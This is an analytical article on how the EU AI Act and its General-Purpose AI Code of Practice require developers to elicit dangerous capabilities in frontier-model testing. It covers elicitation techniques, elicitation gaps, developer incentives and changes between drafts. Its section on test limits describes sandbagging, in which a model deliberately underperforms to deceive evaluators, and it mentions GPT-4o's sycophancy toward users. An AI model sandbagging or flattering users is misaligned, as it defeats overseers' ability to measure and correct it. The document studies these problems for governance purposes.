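# How statutes and codes specify required effort in eliciting AI model capabilities

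## Why a test result depends on how hard the tester tries

Elicitation is the work of bringing out an artificial intelligence (AI) model's full capability, for example by writing better prompts, giving the model tools or training it further. It has become a legal matter because governments have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, so a law that requires testing must either specify how hard testers have to try or leave that question to developers, regulators and courts. The European Union addresses the question directly in the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), or "the Code". According to the European Commission, this chapter concerns only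 the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

### Evaluations, thresholds and lower bounds

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Testers might give the model written questions about virology, have it try to break into a practice network with planted weaknesses, or compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. The result measures the model's ability, not the probability that anyone will come to harm, which also depends on who can use the model and what they want from it.

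A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator has chosen in advance to trigger some action, such as stronger safeguards, tighter security or a halt to release. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, developers currently use capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Most companies describe the threshold in words, as something the model would enable somebody to do, and treat test scores as evidence of whether a model has reached it. One exception is the developer xAI, which sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science backed by dozens of governments.

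A model that completes a task unaided can do it, but a model that fails does not necessarily lack the ability. It may have misread the instructions, run out of time, hit a fault in the testing software or refused to answer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, where a low score can come from incidental failures rather than a lack of ability. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers who have tried several methods know that the model can do at least as well as it did under the best of them, but not how much better it would do under a method they never tried.

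*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 scientists and officials in May 2026, applies this reasoning to risk. The worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the model might do, and tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Its example concerns a behaviour rather than a skill. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect how strongly GPT-4o flattered and agreed with users, including some who were harming themselves.

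A test result is a reliable lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. Test questions sometimes leak into training data, and a model that has memorised the answers will score above its real ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, cautioned in its 2024 guidelines that testers will also overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss real failures as accidents. A developer has a strong reason to look for these errors because they raise the score, but can more easily tolerate errors that lower it.

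How reassuring a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability is depends on how likely the same procedure is to succeed with a model that has the ability. Let *q*₁ be the chance of success with such a model and *q*₀ the chance with a model that lacks the ability. The model without the ability is then (1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁) times as likely to produce a failure as the model with it. If *q*₀ is zero and *q*₁ is 90%, the ratio is ten, and a failure is decent evidence of safety. If *q*₁ is only 30%, the ratio drops to about 1.4, and a failure is very weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) builds its analysis on these two rates. It also points out that a score depends jointly on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the way testers drew their samples, although people often speak of it as a property of the model alone. A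 different procedure can therefore give the same model a different score.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes that a capability claim applies only to the configuration tested if it doesn't describe the elicitation used.

### What testers do, and what they can miss

The simplest way to elicit a capability is to write a better prompt, one that asks the model to plan ahead or split a problem into steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists further techniques: giving the model a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

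Many of these techniques depend on *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work in many steps. With scaffolding, a model that would otherwise answer a question and stop can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

*Test-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while it answers, whether for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Testers control it through settings such as the maximum answer length and the number of attempts they count.

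*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on chosen examples or tasks. Unlike the techniques above, it changes the model itself, so testers need access that ordinary customers may not have.

Developers also train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in the test results. To get around this, testers can use a *helpful-only version* of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse.

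*Under-elicitation* is testing that misses some of a model's capability because the testers did too little to bring it out. Its size, the *elicitation gap*, is the difference between the score the testers obtained and the score better elicitation would obtain. Nobody can observe the gap directly at the time of the test, because nobody has yet obtained the second score. It usually becomes apparent later, when users with better tools get more out of the model than the testers did. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says the gap usually arises when evaluators allow a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker scaffolding than people will realistically use once it is on the market. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR result that, on some tasks, the gap can be large enough to exceed the difference between one model version and the next.

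More effort does not always bring a test result closer to what a model can do. A model may *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform in a test, however carefully the testers prompt it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) analyses this problem using a mathematical model of an evaluator and an examinee. If the examinee can draw every distinction the evaluator draws, it can reproduce exactly the behaviour of a weaker system. Pressing the examinee harder then gains nothing, though changing the evaluator can help. The result concerns an idealised case in which the evaluator can observe only behaviour. It still shows a limit of any law written in terms of effort, because behavioural tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

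### One model and three verdicts

Whether a company classes a model as dangerous can depend on when its testers stop trying to raise the model's score. Suppose a company tests a new model on a set of cyberattack tasks, and its policy treats a score of 50% or higher as dangerous. With a plain prompt, the model scores 22%. The testers then give it tools and let it make repeated attempts, and the score rises to 38%. Finally, they fine-tune it on similar tasks, and it scores 55%.

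The model exceeds the threshold. But a company that stopped testing after the first round would have reported a score less than half the threshold, and one that stopped after the second would have reported a score 12 points below it. Neither company would have had to falsify or hide a result, and a reader who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt that the model was safe.

The elicitation gap was at least 33 points after the first round and at least 17 after the second. Both gaps could be larger, because a more skilled team might have reached 60% or 70% instead of 55%. The testers could not have calculated the gap from the scores they had. The rise from 22% to 38% gave them reason to suspect that more effort would raise the score further, but they could not tell from it how much fine-tuning would add.

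A company does not always need to use every elicitation technique. The 50% threshold presumably represents a real-world danger under some assumed way of using the model. If nobody outside the company will ever be able to fine-tune the model, and its weights (the numbers that make up the model) are safe from theft, 38% may be the more relevant figure for what customers can do with it. If the company intends to publish the weights, anybody with modest resources can carry out the third step. A threshold is therefore incomplete without a stated level of elicitation, and two companies with the same 50% in their policies may be applying quite different standards.

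### Why a developer may stop early

A score above the threshold settles the matter, but a score below it never shows that testers have done enough, because another month of work might change the answer. If testers go by their best result, further elicitation can raise that result but cannot lower it. For a company that hopes to release the model, more work costs money and might turn a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one, but not the reverse.

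Thorough testing takes money and labour. METR designed its 2024 guidelines as a compromise between safety and expense, and hoped that a small, experienced team that was already set up could carry them out within a month. It still called the work labour-intensive, because people have to read through the model's failures, decide which ones are easy to fix, and fix them. It also accepted that the result might still underestimate the model's capabilities. Realistic tests cost even more when they need many qualified participants or a lot of computing power.

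Yet expense does not explain every omission. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* quotes a statement in which Anthropic, the leading developer that makes the Claude models, acknowledged running some of its tests without simple, well-known methods. The company gave two examples, neither of which requires further training: best-of-N, which means taking several answers and keeping the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to reason in steps. Anthropic also said it believed the resulting gap was small, but the post questions whether this is consistent with the company's earlier statements. The acknowledgment is not evidence that Anthropic left the methods out in order to get a low score.

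Developers are also under pressure to release models quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a developer risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor if it holds back a model for more testing. The best models improve from month to month, so even a few weeks' delay shortens the time a new model leads the market.

A high score can also lead to losses for the company that developed the model, and the people who run the tests usually work for that company. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 required stronger evaluations, safeguards and security for any model that crossed a capability threshold. Other companies' policies have included harsher consequences. In the versions tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's policy ruled out releasing a model in its "High" risk tier, and OpenAI's called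 for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level until specified safeguards were in place. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, assessments of this kind decide whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

Developers do not always act on these incentives. In 2025 several announced that they could not rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a threshold, and they applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. A company with that policy gains little by stopping early, because an inconclusive test leads to the same safeguards as a high score. The incentive to stop early is strongest where the rules treat any score below the threshold as a pass.

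### Four things a legal text can fix

Lawmakers can regulate how hard testers try, and not just whether they test, in four ways. They can set the inputs, such as hours, staff and computing power. They can require testers to get at least as much out of the model as a particular kind of attacker could. They can set a quality standard, such as "state of the art" or "reasonable care", whose meaning changes as the field's methods improve. Or they can require testers to record what they did, so that somebody else can judge the effort afterwards.

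The Code combines all four, and the example of the invented company shows a reason to do so. Suppose the company stopped at 38%. Under a rule about hours, it might comply fully by spending a month on tools and repeated attempts, without any fine-tuning. Under a comparator, its compliance would depend on whether the relevant attackers could fine-tune the model themselves. Under a quality standard, experts would argue over whether competent testers of cyberattack skills now routinely fine-tune. If the law required only a record, the company could comply by truthfully recording that it had done no fine-tuning.

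## The elicitation duty in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (paragraph 1, point (a)). The article does not mention elicitation. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to find and reduce *systemic risks*. These are risks specific to the most capable models that could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

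This wording leaves open how hard a developer must try. "State of the art" describes the protocols and tools, not the work that testers do with them. A developer could run the best available set of cyberattack tasks with a plain prompt and argue that it had used a state-of-the-art tool. A regulator could reply that a protocol includes how testers elicit a model's abilities, so one without serious elicitation is not state of the art. The regulator has the better argument, because a test that brings out little of a model's ability does little to identify risks. The word "standardised" creates a separate difficulty, because methods usually become standard only after wide adoption, when they may no longer be state of the art.

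CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague on how developers should carry out their duties. In April 2026 the Institute for Law & AI and a University of Cambridge research centre launched the Cambridge Commentary, a legal analysis that starts with the chapter of the Act containing Article 55. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said in the institute's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Point (a) of Article 55 has the same wording in the Act as published in July 2024 and in the online edition that also carries the final Code.

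### Which developers the duty binds

The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Chapter V of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change that figure as technology develops.

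The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that the duties would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind in July 2025. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or make the presumption easier to contest. If the threshold stays the same, a duty written for the leading laboratories will also bind developers of far less capable models.

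### What a signature changes

A developer can show that it complies with Article 55 by following an approved code of practice, meeting a European harmonised standard once one exists, or satisfying the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European body adopts at the Commission's request. A developer that meets one is presumed to have met the legal duties the standard covers.

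The Code gives no such presumption. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted it, call it a "voluntary tool", and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the EU AI Act. A signatory that follows all the Code's provisions on elicitation could therefore still, in principle, breach Article 55. Reliance on the Code is also temporary, because the Act allows it only until a harmonised standard appears.

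A developer that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 but cannot rely on the Code's detailed account of how to comply. Meta declined to sign, citing concerns about innovation in Europe, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). xAI has therefore made the same elicitation commitments as a company that signed the whole Code. Meta would have to persuade the Commission that its own testing is adequate for any model the Act covers. The Code's elicitation clause is an obvious standard for that assessment, although Article 55 does not require the Commission to use it.

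### The wording of Appendix 3.2

The Code adds detail to Article 55's short requirement. Measure 3.2 commits signatories to model evaluations that are at least state of the art, "as specified in Appendix 3". That appendix covers scientific rigour, elicitation, tests of safeguards, staff and resources, and outside evaluators. Its section on elicitation, Appendix 3.2, is two sentences long.

Signatories to the Code must ensure that their evaluations have "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and they must achieve this "by using at least state-of-the-art techniques". The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to identify that forefront. Because the requirement applies to both the level and the techniques,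 a developer would fall short by applying an advanced technique half-heartedly or by spending months on an outdated one.

Testers must elicit a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so the duty covers more than what the model can do. Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances are what the model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do, for example through access to tools or computing power. The "and/or" gives developers some room to decide which of the four matter for a given risk.

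The techniques must "minimise" both the risk of under-elicitation, a term the Code does not define, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. Both requirements bind signatories, but "minimise" has no natural stopping point. Taken literally, it would require a developer to continue as long as further work could reduce either risk, and there is nearly always something left to try.

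Two features of the Code make a less extreme reading more plausible. "Minimise" describes the techniques that signatories must use, so a developer can argue that it complied if no better technique was available at the forefront. The Code's recitals, which set out its underlying principles, also call for scrutiny proportionate to the risk. Neither feature would excuse a developer for failing to use a better technique that it knew of and could readily have applied to a serious risk.

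The Code lists the techniques as examples, after the words "such as". They are adapting test-time compute, rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can send in a given time), scaffolding and tools, and conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Under the Code's glossary, items that follow the word "including" are the minimum required, but the drafters did not use that word here, and the glossary does not define "such as". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also treats the level of elicitation and the two aims as requirements and the techniques as examples.

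A developer that does no fine-tuning has therefore not breached the Code by that omission alone. Under the binding parts of the clause, it would still have to show that fine-tuning was not part of the state of the art for this kind of test or would not have brought out more of the model's ability. Using all six techniques is also not enough to comply, since a developer could use each of them badly.

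The second sentence sets two binding minimums, introduced by the words "Signatories will at least". Signatories must match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario. They must also match the context in which they expect the model to be used, and the Code gives equivalent scaffolding and tool access as examples. A developer that assumed unskilled attackers and matched them exactly would meet the requirement about misuse actors, but it would still have to elicit capabilities at a state-of-the-art level.

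### What "can likely be attained"

The glossary defines model elicitation as technical work "to systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. The work should make it possible to measure accurately the full range of these "that can likely be attained". The word "enhance" means that elicitation consists of improving the model, so a developer cannot exclude fine-tuning by arguing that it creates a new ability rather than revealing an old one.

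"Can likely be attained" is less clear, because the definition does not specify who would attain the capability, by when or with what resources. A narrow reading covers only what actual users and attackers will probably achieve, while a broad reading covers whatever a skilled team could probably achieve if it tried. In the previous section's invented example, the company's model scored 38% with tools and repeated attempts and 55% after fine-tuning, and the company's threshold was 50%. If no outsider could ever fine-tune the model, the relevant score would be 38% on the narrow reading and 55% on the broad one, so the model would exceed the threshold only on the broad reading.

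The rest of the Code supports the broad reading. Appendix 3.2 requires developers to "at least" match misuse actors and expected use, and "at least" would add little if elicitation never had to go beyond what those people could achieve. The Code also requires signatories to report on risks "with the model fully elicited", which fits poorly with a test limited to the abilities of ordinary customers. Its recitals call for an interpretation focused on assessing and reducing systemic risk.

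A developer could still reasonably argue for the narrow reading. "Likely" must exclude something, and proportionality counts against spending heavily to discover an ability that nobody will be in a position to use. Even on the broad reading, "likely" means testers need not find every ability a model could conceivably show after unlimited work, but it doesn't specify how probable success must be before they have to try.

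### Lighter tests between full assessments

Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market. Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points the signatory sets, for example by time, training compute or user access. These evaluations "need not adhere to Appendix 3", so the elicitation duty does not apply to them.

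The lighter tests help a developer decide whether to look more closely, but they can fail at this if elicitation is weak. For example, a model might gain a dangerous ability through further training but show it only with good scaffolding. An automated test with plain prompts would miss the ability, and the developer would see no reason to run the fuller test that might find it.

Other triggers reduce this danger. Signatories must repeat the full process if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing power while it answers. They also include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods", so a better elicitation technique can require a new assessment even if the model has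 not changed. For its most capable models, a signatory must generally repeat the process at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month.

The recitals suggest another way to avoid the full duty. They state that signatories will often need methods at the forefront of the field or beyond, but allow a less advanced method where it is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". Appendix 3.2 contains no such exception, so it is unclear how far a developer can rely on this one. It is also hard to rule out a risk conclusively with a poorly elicited test. The exception makes most sense for a model so weak that no plausible improvement in elicitation would bring it near a dangerous level of capability.

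### Models that resemble a safe one

Appendix 2 eases some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

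The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

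The developer of a qualifying model need not appoint independent external evaluators, give outside researchers free access after release or update the Model Report every six months. No provision of the Code expressly releases the developer from Appendix 3.2 in its own tests, but the exemption removes a whole round of elicited testing, because outside evaluators would have had to follow Appendix 3, including its elicitation clause. The Code also allows developers to reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate, and Appendix 2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process without listing them all.

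The exemption therefore depends heavily on the benchmark comparison, and on whether the developer must elicit both models well when running it. If elicitation improves one model more than the other, it can reverse the result. Suppose the reference model scores 40% with plain prompts and the new model scores 39%. With good tools, the reference model scores 48% and the new model, which had far more practice with tools in training, scores 61%. The new model would qualify for the exemption under the plain-prompt comparison but not under the comparison with tools.

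The text supports both answers. Appendix 2 requires that the benchmarks "must have been run pursuant to Measure 3.2". That measure requires evaluations as specified in Appendix 3, which contains the elicitation duty, so together these provisions would require state-of-the-art elicitation for the benchmarks. But the opening of Appendix 3 limits it to evaluations during the full assessment process. A developer could argue that a light-weight screening test comes before that process, and that requiring full elicitation would defeat the purpose of a shortcut.

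The argument that the Code requires good elicitation here is stronger. "Light-weight" describes the benchmark, and testers can run a short, cheap set of tasks with proper scaffolding and repeated attempts. The Code's permission to disregard Appendix 3 applies to "lighter-touch" evaluations under Measure 1.2, a different provision. The sentence about Measure 3.2 would also have very little effect if it did not make the standards of Appendix 3 apply. However, the drafters did not add a reference to Appendix 3.2, which would have settled the question.

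A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference model without having been tested under Appendix 3.2. If the developer compares an old score obtained with weak elicitation to a new score obtained with strong elicitation, the new model will look more dangerous relative to the reference than it is, which errs on the side of caution. If the old score came from the stronger methods, the new model could receive an exemption it does not qualify for. The safest course is to retest both models with equally thorough elicitation.

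### How the drafts changed

The experts produced three drafts before the final text. The Commission published the first on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the draft's testing standard as "best-in-class evaluation practices". The second draft, which appeared on the Commission's website on 19 December 2024, contained a detailed measure on elicitation. The table shows how the main elements changed after that.

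| Element | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of elicitation | State of the art | State of the art, "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk | At least the state of the art |
| Extent of what testers must elicit | No stated limit | The "upper limit" of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities | The full range that "can likely be attained" |
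| Techniques | Examples in the measure | Examples in a proposed recital | Examples in Appendix 3.2 |
| Misuse actors | Match their realistic capabilities | Match their realistic capabilities, where they play a role in the scenario | Match their capabilities, as a minimum |
| Expected use | Separate measures | Separate measures | Match it, as a minimum |
| Comparison with the developer's other projects | Yes, with targets for engineering hours | None | None |

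The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came closest to setting a standard an inspector could check. It presumed that elicitation was state of the art when a developer's combination of techniques matched the best-known combination for that model or comparable ones, including techniques the developer used internally and those outsiders had documented and could reproduce. An inspector could have asked to see how the company got its best results outside safety testing, then checked whether its safety testers had used the same methods.

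For the most severe risks, the second draft also required developers to roughly match the elicitation effort they spent on their leading non-safety research projects. It proposed that engineering hours spent on elicitation should average 75% of those for the largest internal non-safety project for the highest risk tiers, and 33% for lower tiers. The draft did not make clear whether to count all of that project's engineering hours or only those spent on elicitation, which could have changed the targets greatly.

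The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed these targets on the grounds that counting hours seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many developers and "would not be sufficient either". It also dropped several other numerical targets because companies could meet them on paper without achieving their purpose. The objection to hours is sound as far as it goes, because a poor team can log as many hours as a good one. But the comparison with commercial work was still useful because it would have exposed a company that put its best engineers on product performance and left safety testing to a few people with basic tools. The third draft dropped the general requirement to match non-safety projects along with the percentages, and the final Code did not restore it.

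The third draft set an ambitious goal instead of numbers: testers were to elicit the "upper limit" of what the model could do, including capabilities that were only reasonably foreseeable. But the drafters also stressed proportionality, especially where the misuse actors in a scenario could not elicit the model fully. If a regulator had cited the "upper limit" to demand more elicitation, a developer facing unskilled attackers could have cited proportionality to justify stopping early.

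The final text removes some of that conflict. Samwald and colleagues made the abilities of misuse actors a minimum, added "at least" before "state-of-the-art", and removed the reference to proportionality from the elicitation clause, leaving proportionality as a general principle in the recitals. These changes strengthened the duty, but dropping "upper limit" weakened it, because a capability that "can likely be attained" may fall well short of the most a model could do.

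The final Code also moved foreseeable improvements out of the elicitation clause. Developers must now account for them through the safety margin, an allowance they add when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for later gains in capability and possible under-elicitation. The wording on the margin also became softer. The second draft required a "considerable" margin and the third a "sufficiently wide" one, while the final Code requires one that is "appropriate for the systemic risk".

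The final Code loosened the exemption for similar models in one respect and tightened it in another. In the third draft, the exemption covered only models derived directly from a safe one, for example by fine-tuning or compression, and the drafters warned that a broad definition could open "a big loop-hole". The final Code dropped the requirement of direct derivation. But it requires developers to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, whereas the third draft required only that sufficiently qualified evaluators run them. This change is further evidence that the drafters wanted the comparison to meet the Code's standards for testing, including its standard for elicitation.

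## What "state of the art" demands of an evaluator

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least" state-of-the-art elicitation, so how hard a signatory must try depends largely on what "state of the art" means. The Code's glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". *Best practice* means the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as the best at a given time. The glossary places "more innovative" methods at a third level, above the state of the art.

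The glossary also defines an *appropriate* method as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Such a method can come from any of the three levels. Samwald and colleagues used this more flexible term for many duties, such as monitoring a model after release, and a developer can sometimes meet those duties with best practice. Evaluations have to be both state of the art and appropriate for the model and the risk. A tester can therefore fail by using an outdated method, or by using an advanced one that does not suit the risk, such as fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice questions when the concern is a cyberattack with many steps.

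### Why copying other developers is not enough

A signatory that elicits its model exactly as its competitors do meets best practice but not the state of the art as the Code defines it. Suppose every leading developer tests with tools and ten attempts per task, while a university group has repeatedly shown that a short round of fine-tuning elicits more capability from the same models. The definition covers the group's results because it includes the word "research", even though the group has never sold a model.

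Evidence about what companies do can't settle what "state of the art" demands. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft of the Code with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This is good evidence that the measures have precedents in the industry, but it doesn't show that any company's elicitation was at the forefront.

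Many people use "state of the art" and "best practices" interchangeably. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules in different jurisdictions, describes the state of the art as representing "the current best practices", among other things. This could be a defensible reading of Article 55, because the Code's glossary does not govern the Act, but only a developer that has not signed the Code could argue for it.

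Under the Code's definition, the state of the art "goes beyond best practice." It is more sensible to read this as requiring developers to look outside the industry for better methods than as requiring each of them to stay ahead of all the others. A method everybody uses would then remain good enough until somebody demonstrates a better one. Under a literal reading, an excellent new method would become best practice once every developer adopted it, and would no longer be state of the art. Signatories could then fall out of compliance because they had all adopted it.

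### Why the forefront is hard to identify

The best elicitation method may be a trade secret that a company discovered while trying to improve its products. Its competitors can hardly be at fault for not using a technique they have never heard of, but the company could not credibly claim to minimise under-elicitation if its product team routinely got more out of the same model than its safety testers did. The required effort would therefore differ between companies and be highest for the one that made the discovery. The recitals encourage signatories to share evaluation methods and advance the state of the art, but no measure obliges them to publish a technique. A company that does publish one makes testing more expensive for its competitors, and perhaps for itself if they publish in return.

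Some methods are also dangerous to publish. A technique that draws out what a model knows about pathogens would work just as well for someone planning an attack. Under the Code, a developer normally cannot delay an outside evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days, but a longer delay is allowed if disclosure would materially increase the risk. The developer can also leave details out of its own public summaries to protect its safeguards. These rules are reasonable, but they may keep developers from seeing part of the forefront they are supposed to match.

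Another difficulty is the conflict in Article 55, noted earlier, between "standardised" and "state of the art". interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains the Act's broad wording as a response to the problem that specific rules quickly become obsolete while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. A standards body could approve methods before they are widely adopted, but this is risky because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, evidence that risk management practices work in the real world remains limited. A standard written now could entrench a method that later turns out to miss a great deal, and if the standard were harmonised, developers could keep relying on it for their presumption of compliance.

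Two readings of "standardised" would ease this conflict. The word may require only a written procedure that a developer applies in the same way to every model, whether or not a standards body has approved it. Alternatively, a standard could fix the procedure around elicitation and leave the techniques open. It might require testers to try every technique on a current list, develop their methods on one set of tasks, score the model on another and report the best result. The list could then change every month without anyone revising the standard.

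Finally, someone has to decide what the state of the art is. Eder and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which methods qualify, how to settle competing claims or when to raise expectations. For now, developers fill much of this gap. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, observes that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose these choices as decisions.

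The question has become more pressing since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office could settle some disputes through guidance, because the recitals call for signatories to interpret the Code in line with that guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a loose precedent. It interprets the Code's commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, using the commitment's wording, context and purpose, and turns the result into a detailed checklist. The same approach would suit Appendix 3.2, although a checklist of elicitation techniques would go out of date much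 faster than one about job responsibilities.

### A proposal to let the wider field decide

Eder and colleagues argue that the wider community of experts, not developers alone, should determine the state of the art. Anyone could advance it, including a university or a civil society group, provided that peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of expert judgement supported the claim. They base this on the Code's definitions, under which best practice depends on acceptance by developers, so a standard that goes beyond it needs validation from another source.

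This reading is plausible, and Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the memo, was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the Code. But "beyond best practice" could also mean "better than best practice", no matter who judges.

The memo proposes three criteria for a state-of-the-art method: availability, proportionality and verifiability. For example, suppose a university group fine-tunes two models on records of successful break-ins to practice networks, and their scores rise by 12 percentage points on networks that were not in the training data.

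A method is available if developers can feasibly use it now. Developers have their models' weights and routinely fine-tune models, so this method is probably available. The group might withhold its training records because the records would help attackers, but Eder and colleagues accept partial disclosure in such cases. The method would still be available if developers could obtain the records privately or make their own from the published description.

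Proportionality weighs a method's effectiveness against its burden. Three weeks' work by two engineers is a modest burden for a 12-point gain if a model is close to a dangerous level of ability, but would achieve little for a model that can barely write a working program. The memo places a state-of-the-art measure at the "optimal frontier" of effectiveness and burden. On an ordinary reading of "frontier", however, a good prompt could also qualify, as the most effective method that takes almost no effort. The criterion therefore needs a further rule about how much effort a developer should make. Eder and colleagues supply part of that rule by saying that precaution justifies more demanding measures, even at greater cost, where a risk is high or uncertain.

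This criterion also makes cost part of the definition of the state of the art, whereas the Code's glossary mentions only the forefront. A developer could use the memo's definition to reintroduce the proportionality wording that the drafters removed from the elicitation clause.

For the method to be verifiable, the group would have to document it well enough for another team to reproduce the 12-point gain, preferably on a different model. The second team should also check that the new practice networks are not near-copies of those in the training records, since a model could then score well from memory. The method would not yet qualify if only the group had seen the gain.

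Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to apply these criteria. Monitoring would reveal gaps in current methods, and anyone could submit evidence for a better method over a secure channel. The Office would assess the claim and announce any change. It would list qualifying methods in a public register, with restricted access to sensitive details. For contested claims, it could consult the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts whose fields include capability evaluation. According to the European Commission, most of its members work in academia, and all have signed declarations of confidentiality.

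### How far the register would help

The proposal works best for dangerous methods. Every developer could learn from a restricted-access register that a technique exists, but only those who needed the details would see them. Panel members could check the technique in confidence. Their scrutiny would be weaker, though, because a handful of people will find fewer mistakes than a whole research field.

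The register would also do much to settle who decides and when, since an AI Office announcement has a date that developers and inspectors can point to. Experts may still disagree about whether a method belongs on the register. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* maps where the field needs more progress before it can reach meaningful consensus.

A register could also reconcile "standardised" with "state of the art", because a fixed description lets every developer apply a listed method in the same way. But assessing a method takes time, so the register would always lag somewhat behind the forefront. Developers would be tempted to treat it as the most they had to do. If they all used only the listed methods, the register would become a catalogue of best practice rather than the state of the art.

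Trade secrets are the hardest problem for the proposal. A method that only its owner has validated fails the verifiability test, so it would not count as state of the art even for the company that uses it. That company could then run its safety tests with weaker public methods. Other parts of Appendix 3.2 limit this by requiring the company to minimise under-elicitation and to match the scaffolding and tools it expects people to use with the model, including any secret scaffolding it builds into its own products. But a company has little reason to volunteer a secret technique for the register, even through a secure channel.

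### When a less advanced method is enough

The Code makes an exception for risks that a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out, and it calls generally for proportionate scrutiny. Its recitals also give credit for alternative means that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Recitals guide the interpretation of the Code's commitments, so a developer would be unwise to treat them as independent exemptions.

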